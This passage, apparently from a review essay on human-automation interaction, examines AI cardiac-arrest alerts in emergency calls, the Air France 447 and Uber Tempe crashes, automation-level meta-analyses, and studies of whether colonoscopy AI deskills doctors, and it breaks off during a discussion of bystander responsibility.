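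Checking an alert is also much harder on the telephone than in a simulated chemical plant. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, found that misunderstandings about a patient's breathing are a frequent reason for missed cardiac arrests. In one American study they reviewed, callers had given contradictory information about consciousness in 54% of unrecognised cases. A dispatcher who responds to a correct alert by asking whether the patient is breathing may hear the same mistaken "yes" that misled them before, and dismiss the alert.

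### What the trial could not test

All the dispatchers worked with the software installed, so the trial tested the effect of showing an alert, not the effect of having the software. If having it made dispatchers listen less carefully, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not have revealed the change.

Suppressing alerts created artificial misses on 336 calls, where the software detected an arrest but dispatchers got no warning. They recognised 90.5% of these arrests anyway, which suggests that few were simply waiting for an alert. However, because of the server problems, the suppressed alerts and the software's own misses, dispatchers would have seen an alert for only about a third of all cardiac arrests (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.85 ≈ 0.32). In routine use, with working servers and every alert shown, they would see one for about 85%, and might then be more likely to take the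 absence of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest.

The trial also left out the roughly 166 arrests that the software missed, the cases in which omission errors would occur. Dispatchers' overall hit rate was higher than in the 2014 recordings (77.5% compared with 72.4%), so there is no obvious sign that the software had made them less attentive. But staff, training and the mix of calls could all have changed between 2014 and the trial. Blomberg and colleagues also note that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and become better at recognising arrests without an alert.

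A direct test would assign whole shifts or call centres to work with or without the software. In the group without it, the software would still run, hidden from dispatchers, to identify the arrests it missed. The trial would have to be very large, because dispatchers working alone in 2014 recognised few of the arrests the software missed. A more sensitive measure might be how soon dispatchers ask about consciousness and breathing, since the software also depends on the answers.

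### Newer AI in emergency call centres

Later research has done little to answer this question. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies from a literature search up to June 2024. Only one was a randomised trial, which tested machine-learning alerts and found no difference in recognition.

A newer Swedish trial concerns how dispatchers decide who should wait when there are more patients than ambulances. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied whether machine-generated risk scores help dispatchers identify the patients at highest risk. These patients are often elderly and have non-specific symptoms, according to the trial's protocol, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch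 (MADLAD)* (2021). A score that ranks waiting patients does not interrupt anyone with a false alarm, but it could draw attention away from a patient whose risk it underestimates.

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) examines where AI might fit into a dispatcher's work, drawing on observations at a centre that sends specialist critical-care teams. It divides the work into three decisions and identifies the first as the most promising place for unobtrusive assistance. The study did not test whether such assistance would improve detection.

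Other systems take over different parts of the call. UC San Diego's *AI powered CPR coach outperforms 911 dispatchers in guiding bystander resuscitation* compares the instructions that AI and dispatchers give after someone has recognised the cardiac arrest, based on 12 real emergency calls. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed American centres now use AI to handle non-emergency calls.

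When an AI system handles non-emergency calls alone, there may be nobody to notice its mistakes. In Copenhagen, where software listened for cardiac arrests, a dispatcher heard every call, whether or not the software flagged it. If a system working alone mistakes a dying patient's gasps for normal breathing, no dispatcher hears the call. A false alarm in such a system may take only a few minutes of a dispatcher's time, so it makes sense for the system to transfer a call on much weaker evidence than would justify sending an ambulance.

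## What happens when the machine hands control back

A dispatcher who takes over a call from an AI system has missed the start of the conversation, and the patient may already be dying. People face the same problem whenever a machine reaches the limit of what it can handle. They have to notice that it needs help, work out what is happening and act. Let n, u and a be the time that noticing, understanding and acting take, and let T be the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment when action would still help. The person can rescue the situation only if they choose the right action and

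n + u + a ≤ T

An alarm shortens the time a person takes to notice that the machine has handed back control, but if it gives no reason, it may not shorten the time they take to understand the situation. Without a noticeable signal, a person can take all the available time just to notice the handover. Gouraud and colleagues describe an accident in which the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft slowly descended in clear weather and crashed.

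### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over a task that a machine has been doing. They may be slow to see that something is wrong, unsure whether to step in, or unable to find the right response. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described the problem in 1995 as a loss of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver with good situation awareness sees brake lights ahead, realises the traffic has stopped, and expects to reach it within seconds.

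Someone who supervises a machine only compares what they see with what they expect, rather than choosing each action and seeing its effect as they would when steering. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which air traffic controllers who passively monitored traffic were poor at spotting conflicts between aircraft. As the traffic got heavier, they also remembered less of it and took longer to answer questions about it.

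As with complacency, researchers cannot infer a loss of situation awareness from the failure it is meant to explain. A better test is to ask people about the state of the system before anything goes wrong, then see whether their answers predict how well they cope.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

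The autopilot was flying the aircraft at about 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a backup mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

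| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An alarm sounds. One co-pilot takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left side works again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The co-pilot at the controls increases thrust and raises the nose |
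| 97 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft has stalled and is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilots noticed almost immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, and both soon remarked on the speed readings. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which covers how to set the nose angle and thrust. Meanwhile, the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The monitoring co-pilot saw the climb and told the other several times to descend. The co-pilot at the controls lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

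Within a minute of the disconnection, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. The original fault was brief, with the three speed displays wrong for between 29 seconds and about a minute. The left one was working again before the second stall warning began.

### Attention, displays, training and startle

Automation complacency explains little of this. In the few minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilots warned the cabin crew about turbulence, adjusted the weather radar, changed course, slowed down and turned on engine de-icing. The speed readings first went wrong about a second before the disconnection, so closer checking could hardly have warned them. The BEA says that crews monitoring reliable automation in cruise are confident and concentrate less, which helps to explain the co-pilots' surprise.

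The investigators found problems with attention after the handover. The aircraft was rolling from side to side, and the co-pilot at the controls became absorbed in levelling the wings. The other co-pilot read out warning messages and then tried to call the captain back, so he spent less time watching where the aircraft was going. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the second stall warning, and the BEA thought the crew might not have identified the stall warning amid the noise. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning, so the recordings cannot show whether they failed to take it in or thought it was false.

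The displays made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the crew got no message saying so. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. At one point the bars indicated that the pilot should raise the nose, although the correct response to the stall warning was to lower it.

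The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, brought valid readings back and restarted it. At least twice, the co-pilot at the controls seems to have reacted by raising the nose again, which silenced the warning.

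Training had not prepared the co-pilots for this situation. They had never practised flying by hand or using the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at low altitude, where they expected the warning and knew what to do. A simulator session a few months earlier had covered unreliable airspeed, but without the long series of messages that appeared on the night of the accident.

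The BEA attributed the first sharp movement of the controls partly to startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden shock. Startle does not explain why the co-pilot kept raising the nose. The investigators listed several possible reasons, including his concentration on controlling the roll and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but could not choose between them.

Crews in earlier incidents had responded in some of the same ways. When their airspeed readings failed, almost all crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, so ignoring a brief warning was not enough to cause a crash. Air France 447 climbed steeply, which made its second stall warning urgent. Better displays might have shown the crew what was wrong, and practice at high altitude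 might have prevented the climb even while they did not yet know.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

If automation leaves pilots with time to think, they could use that time to prepare for a failure. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator towards New York and asked them every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated.

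Pilots could let the computer manage the descent or plan it themselves and enter each target altitude and speed.

| Type of thought | Pilot plans the descent (24 answers) | Computer manages the descent (120 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate task | 50% | 27% |
| The flight more generally | 29% | 56% |
| Unrelated to the flight | 21% | 18% |

With more automation, pilots thought about the wider flight almost twice as often. Contrary to Gouraud and colleagues' reading of this experiment, pilots reported slightly fewer unrelated thoughts when the computer managed the descent. Having nothing to do mattered more than automation, and unrelated thoughts reached 25% of answers when pilots were not operating the automation. They made up 21% of answers when the flight was going to plan, but only 7% when the pilot was about to miss a required altitude or speed.

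Pilots chose their own level of automation, so these results are correlations. The pilots may have let the computer manage the descent when they already had time to think ahead.

In a second experiment, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the researchers decided how much automation 16 pilots would use. Unrelated thoughts took up 20.0% of the pilots' time when they flew with the autopilot, 11.7% when they flew by hand with guidance from a flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. This is better evidence that automation encourages mind wandering, because the pilots did not choose the level of automation themselves. However, they used the autopilot only while arriving at the airport, whereas they also flew by hand during the landing approach and an aborted landing. These busier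 phases may account for part of the difference.

### Which skills had weakened

The second experiment also tested whether pilots could still do the work that automation normally does. Their hand-eye skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes when flying by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot. With so few errors, the difference could be due to chance.

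The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. All 16 had trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacons, but none had practised it recently. All but one could still tune in a beacon, but when the pilots navigated this way, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

The researchers also turned off the system that alerts pilots to faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. One made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Recognising such faults was another mental task that gave pilots more trouble than handling the controls. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that following what the computer does may help pilots maintain these skills, though pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder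 to follow.

The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how much anyone's skills had declined. In a 1971 study that the researchers describe, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

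The Air France co-pilots' trouble with the controls does not contradict this. They had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so that skill could not have faded.

### The Tempe crash

Drivers may have only seconds to take over. In March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the automated driving system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the crash happened at ten in the evening, about 19 minutes into the operator's drive, on a dry road with street lighting.

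*Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* (Bus & Motorcoach News) reports that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. It kept switching between labels such as "vehicle" and "other", and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console, where her phone was. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

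Suppose a distracted driver needs one second to look up, one to understand the scene and half a second to brake. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact would come too late, while one at 5.6 seconds would leave 3.1 seconds for the car to slow down. But a system that warned the driver about every object it could not identify would raise many false alarms, and drivers might learn to ignore it. In this case, better software would have helped more than an earlier warning. Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

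Complacency is a much more plausible explanation here than for Air France 447. The operator's job was to watch an unfinished system on a public road, where a miss could kill someone, so looking away is hard to defend as a sensible use of attention. The job was also badly designed for keeping anyone alert. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two operators per car to one, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. A second operator might have been watching the road, although two-person crews did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight experiment.

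The Nation Thailand reports that the NTSB wanted US regulators to check whether companies testing automated cars had adequate plans for monitoring their operators' engagement. A camera that detects a driver looking away could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. It would have been relevant in Tempe, where the operator was looking down for an extended period, but it would not have helped the Air France co-pilots, who were already trying to read their instruments.

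Experimental cars with paid operators are unusual, so one crash in such a car is a poor guide to how most drivers behave. Many ordinary cars now have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on these systems as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some found that it led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

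### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues addressed this question in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each experiment by how many of the four steps it covered, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and how much it did at each step. They then calculated how well this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance. A score of 1 means more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means it always went with worse.

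Routine performance tended to be better with more automation, with an average score of 0.51 across 16 experiments. But when the automation broke down and people had to do the job manually, their performance tended to be worse the more automation they had been using, with an average score of −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness also tended to be worse with more automation, with a score of −0.29. However, the researchers counted some failures to notice the machine's mistakes as evidence of poor situation awareness, so this result cannot independently explain why people missed them.

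Automation seemed to do the most harm when it went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. In experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. People may stay familiar with the situation when they choose actions themselves. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the idea that this boundary matters is promising but has little evidence.

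Rankings also cannot show whether the gains outweigh the losses. Let q be the share of cases in which the automation breaks down, G the average gain from more automation in a routine case, and D the extra harm it causes in a breakdown. More automation is worthwhile overall when

(1 − q) × G > q × D

If the automation breaks down once in 1,000 cases, the extra harm in a breakdown has to be more than 999 times the routine gain before more automation does more harm than good overall. That is possible when the routine gain is a few seconds of saved work and a breakdown can kill hundreds of people. The meta-analysis doesn't report the size of the routine gain or of the extra harm.

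Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of the participants were students doing laboratory tasks they had just learned. Four of the 18 experiments used pilots, air traffic controllers or military personnel. More automation helped routine performance in one of the four, hurt it in another and made no clear difference in the other two. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no clear effect.

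Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full-scale simulator, using four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. Routine performance did not differ clearly between the levels, but the operators' situation awareness improved as automation increased. Perhaps automating the procedures gave operators more time to follow what the plant was doing, much as Casner and Schooler's pilots thought more about the wider flight.

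These results are a good reason not to apply the laboratory findings directly to professionals. They do not show that professionals are immune, because the ranking method treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as no difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection to ranking automation by level. Several airlines once gave pilots a strict hierarchy of automation levels, then abandoned it because pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust in many ways. These systems can also fail separately. On Air France 447, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and stayed off, but the flight director remained engaged and kept reappearing with new instructions. The BEA questioned whether it should be able to reappear without the crew turning it back on.

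## Whether people lose the skill of detection

Casner and colleagues tested pilots only once, so they could not measure deskilling, a decline in unaided performance after a period of using automation. Measuring it requires testing people without the machine both before and after they have used it. The most direct evidence on detection comes from colonoscopy, where three research teams have tracked how often doctors find growths in the bowel without AI.

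### Effort and ability

Someone who detects less while a machine is also watching may be making less effort. If they can still detect as well as before when the machine is off, they have not lost the skill. The experiments in which radiologists missed cancers that an AI had left unmarked cannot show a loss of skill, because the radiologists had the AI's output in front of them.

Testing people with the machine off does not fully distinguish lost ability from reduced effort, because habits formed while using it can persist. Suppose a doctor looks at 90% of growths and recognises 79% of those, catching 71% overall. After some months with AI, the doctor catches only 56% without it. The doctor may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark growths, and now look at only 71% of them while still recognising 79% of those. Or the doctor may look at as many as before but recognise only 62% of them.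 A doctor who searches less carefully might recover after a reminder, while one who has become worse at recognising growths would need retraining.

A trial could separate these causes by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then turning it off for everyone. Changes in patients or workload would affect both groups. The researchers would also test the doctors on recorded clips in which a growth is in plain view. If the doctors who had used AI did worse than the others with patients but just as well with the clips, they could still recognise growths and were probably searching less thoroughly. Repeating the tests some weeks later would show how quickly they recovered. None of the three colonoscopy studies had this design.

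### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark possible polyps in late 2021. After that, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

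The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69).

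The adenoma detection rate is the share of all examined patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, so it depends on how many patients have one as well as on the doctors' hit rate. If 40% of patients had an adenoma both before and after, the hit rate fell from 71% to 56%. But if the share of patients with an adenoma dropped from 40% to about 32%, the detection rate would have fallen just as much with no change in the hit rate.

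The patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, but this cannot explain much of the fall in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points to account for the whole fall. Differences that the researchers did not record could matter more, since they did not know why over a third of the patients had a colonoscopy.

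Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the extra work may also have made doctors less careful. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and the study had no data on how long the withdrawal took. Romańczyk told Science in Poland (*Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy*) that the team did not know whether doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The researchers could not check whether detection later recovered because the mix of patients changed again.

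On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies (186 of 734), also below the rate before they started using it. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. Lower-risk patients or hurried examinations would explain a fall on days both with and without AI. But the doctors may also have become worse at searching, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The fall on AI days could also be due to chance.

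Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, if using it had already made the doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

### Who declined, and what they missed

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* emphasises that the best performers seemed to decline the most. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, from 29.4% and 39.7%, by 8.4 and 12.1 points respectively. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the lost detections. However, a group that does unusually well in one period has often been lucky as well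 as skilled, so it tends to do less well in the next. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the larger falls at the better centres.

Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six), though these numbers are too small to be reassuring. Patients in whom they found any adenomas still had an average of 1.9 detected. This average should also have fallen slightly if doctors were overlooking more adenomas, but could have stayed the same if fewer patients had them. However, the expected drop is well within the study's margin of error.

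Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors who rely on AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but better exposure should reveal more adenomas, and the Polish doctors found fewer. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

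### No decline in Japan

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results exceed or fall short of a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that does not subtracts 0.25, so the total climbs as long as doctors beat the target.

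Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they started using AI got better at unaided colonoscopy, and the others showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so three more years of practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. The editorial also says that the fall in detection in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were experienced.

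Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors had found more cancers and other serious growths without AI than with it. They suggested that AI might distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team gave the rates of invasive cancer as 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but their counts of 31 and 16 would be 1.3% and 0.7% of the matched patients. Because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, the team thought AI was unlikely to make much difference to whether doctors saw them. They thought the two groups of patients probably differed in a way the matching had missed.

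This is more plausible than doctors overlooking large cancers because of a box around a small polyp. But it weakens the original study, because groups that differed in their risk of cancer may have differed in their risk of adenomas too. According to the reply, the same doctors also worked with and without AI throughout, so it is hard to separate the immediate effect of the AI from anything they learned from it.

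### No clear change in Norway

In Norway, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 of these colonoscopies from three clinics. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

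| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for unaided detection after AI versus before it was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This estimate adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. With a starting detection rate of 28.3%, the interval corresponds to a final rate of 23.1% to 30.6%. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 would give a final rate of 21.4%. The interval therefore excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but includes falls of up to about five percentage points.

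Individual doctors' results varied around the average. After AI was introduced, three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than before, and three found them more often. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% is based on only 47 colonoscopies. Chance or differences between patients could easily explain changes of this size, so these results do not show that AI weakened some doctors' skills and improved others'.

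### Why the results may differ

Unlike the Polish study, the Norwegian study did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. It did count serrated polyps, which the Polish study mostly excluded. The Polish doctors may have mainly stopped finding very small adenomas, which would fit their steady detection of advanced ones. If so, the Norwegian measure could have missed a similar decline.

The timing also differed. Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian clinics removed it before the final phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed their colonoscopies in that phase an average of about four months later than those with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. Comparing the first few weeks after removal with later months would help test this.

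If the Polish decline is real, a change of habit seems more likely than a loss of ability. The doctors had decades of experience and still did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the later period, so they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have begun to search less thoroughly. That habit could also disappear quickly once the AI was gone for good, as it would have to do to fit the Norwegian results.

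Other changes over time could have affected either result. In Poland, the patients and workload changed within a few months. The Norwegian trial ran from 2021 to 2025, long enough that doctors' improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Neither study had a group that worked without AI throughout, which would have shown how results changed for other reasons.

The difference between the two results might even be due to chance. Researchers compare odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, where the standard errors implied by the published intervals are about 0.10 for Norway and 0.13 for Poland:

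z = (ln 0.93 − ln 0.69) ÷ √(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 1.8

If the true effect were the same in both countries, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Both confidence intervals include, for example, an odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%. A fall of that size would matter if it lasted.

Researchers would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 28% to 25%. They would need more to allow for differences between doctors. Budzyń and colleagues recommend crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. These need fewer doctors, but a loss of skill could carry over from the period with AI into the period without it. Researchers would need to leave a long gap between the periods or test for the carry-over directly.

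### Evidence from other detection tasks

Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which also covers other medical specialties, found direct evidence about unaided skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study, although the Japanese and Norwegian results were already out. It described a decline in unaided detection as an early signal that might not last or occur elsewhere.

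Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which breast-screening readers detected less when they expected computer support. This result does not demonstrate deskilling, because an expectation can change effort immediately, before anyone has had time to lose a skill. Research on pilots comes closer to measuring lost ability, but most of it concerns flying and navigation, and only a little concerns recognising faults.

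Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their concern is reasonable, but a survey cannot show whether they have become worse at detection, and people may not notice such a decline in themselves.

### Can AI train the eye?

AI might also improve unaided detection. A mark can show learners a polyp they would have missed, and a false mark gives them practice in telling a polyp from a harmless fold. But learners learn nothing from a polyp that both they and the AI miss, and if a mark appears too soon, they may not have to search.

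*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it at a Polish centre. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and hard to see, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others.

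The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so its published confidence intervals are too narrow for judging a training method. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If such rates have a standard deviation of six percentage points, the average rates of two randomly chosen groups of three doctors would differ by at least five points about 30% of the time. The doctors may also have differed in talent or had different supervisors.

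Even if the training with AI did help, it may have improved effort more than ability. The doctors who had trained with AI spent about nine minutes withdrawing the camera, compared with eight for the other group, though the records lacked this time for 38% of colonoscopies. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors had learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. Testing both groups on the same clips would show whether the doctors who trained with AI had also become better at recognising polyps.

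The less experienced doctors in Norway provide a more direct comparison of the same people before and after using AI. Their odds of finding a polyp were 1.43 times as high with AI as before it, after adjustment for differences between patients. Once the clinics removed the AI, their odds were only 1.03 times as high as at the start. The higher raw rate in the final phase, 36.3%, is misleading because three of the seven doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase. That phase also included fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found polyps less often.

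The confidence interval for the less experienced doctors, 0.79 to 1.34, is consistent with a modest lasting gain or a modest loss. These doctors had gained an average of about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, so one might have expected some improvement even without AI. The lack of a clear gain is therefore a little less reassuring than it looks, although other research suggests that detection does not always keep improving after initial training.

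The Japanese results suggest that experienced doctors may have more to learn from AI than others do, since only those who already detected adenomas well improved. Perhaps they were better at working out why the AI had marked something, or perhaps they would have improved anyway. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a large study of US veterans' hospitals found higher detection at every skill level with AI switched on, but doctors do not necessarily gain lasting skill from help during a colonoscopy.

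*Training future endoscopists*, a US survey, found that almost 82% of trainees wanted every training programme to offer hands-on experience with AI. Most thought it should begin in the second year or later, perhaps because they wanted to learn to search for polyps on their own first. Orzeszko's trainees used AI in their initial training with no apparent harm, but that study did not compare an early start with a later one.

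## Whether delegation weakens the response to people in distress

A doctor who overlooks a polyp has failed to detect something, but responding to a person in distress requires noticing the suffering, being moved by it and feeling responsible for acting. Handing the watching to a machine could weaken any of these and leave the others intact. Suppose a care home fits its beds with sensors that raise an alarm when a resident gets up at night. Care workers who stop looking into the rooms will not notice a resident lying awake in pain. Those who still look in may feel less for someone they now know mainly through alerts, or they may notice and feel sorry but assume that the system would have called them if anything were really wrong.

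No experiment seems to have directly tested whether people who let a machine watch for distress become worse at recognising it or less willing to respond, so all the evidence is indirect. Researchers have run many experiments on noticing, but mostly with gauges, tumours and circuit boards. Those studying responsibility have looked at how often people help when others could help instead, and at how much control people feel when they share a task with a machine. Researchers have studied the emotional response least.

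### The seizure experiment

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. Darley and Latané tested the idea in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), after the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without helping, an account that later research has questioned. Students sat alone in separate rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom. Every voice except the student's own was a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Because only one microphone worked at a time, the students could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

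| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice was cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
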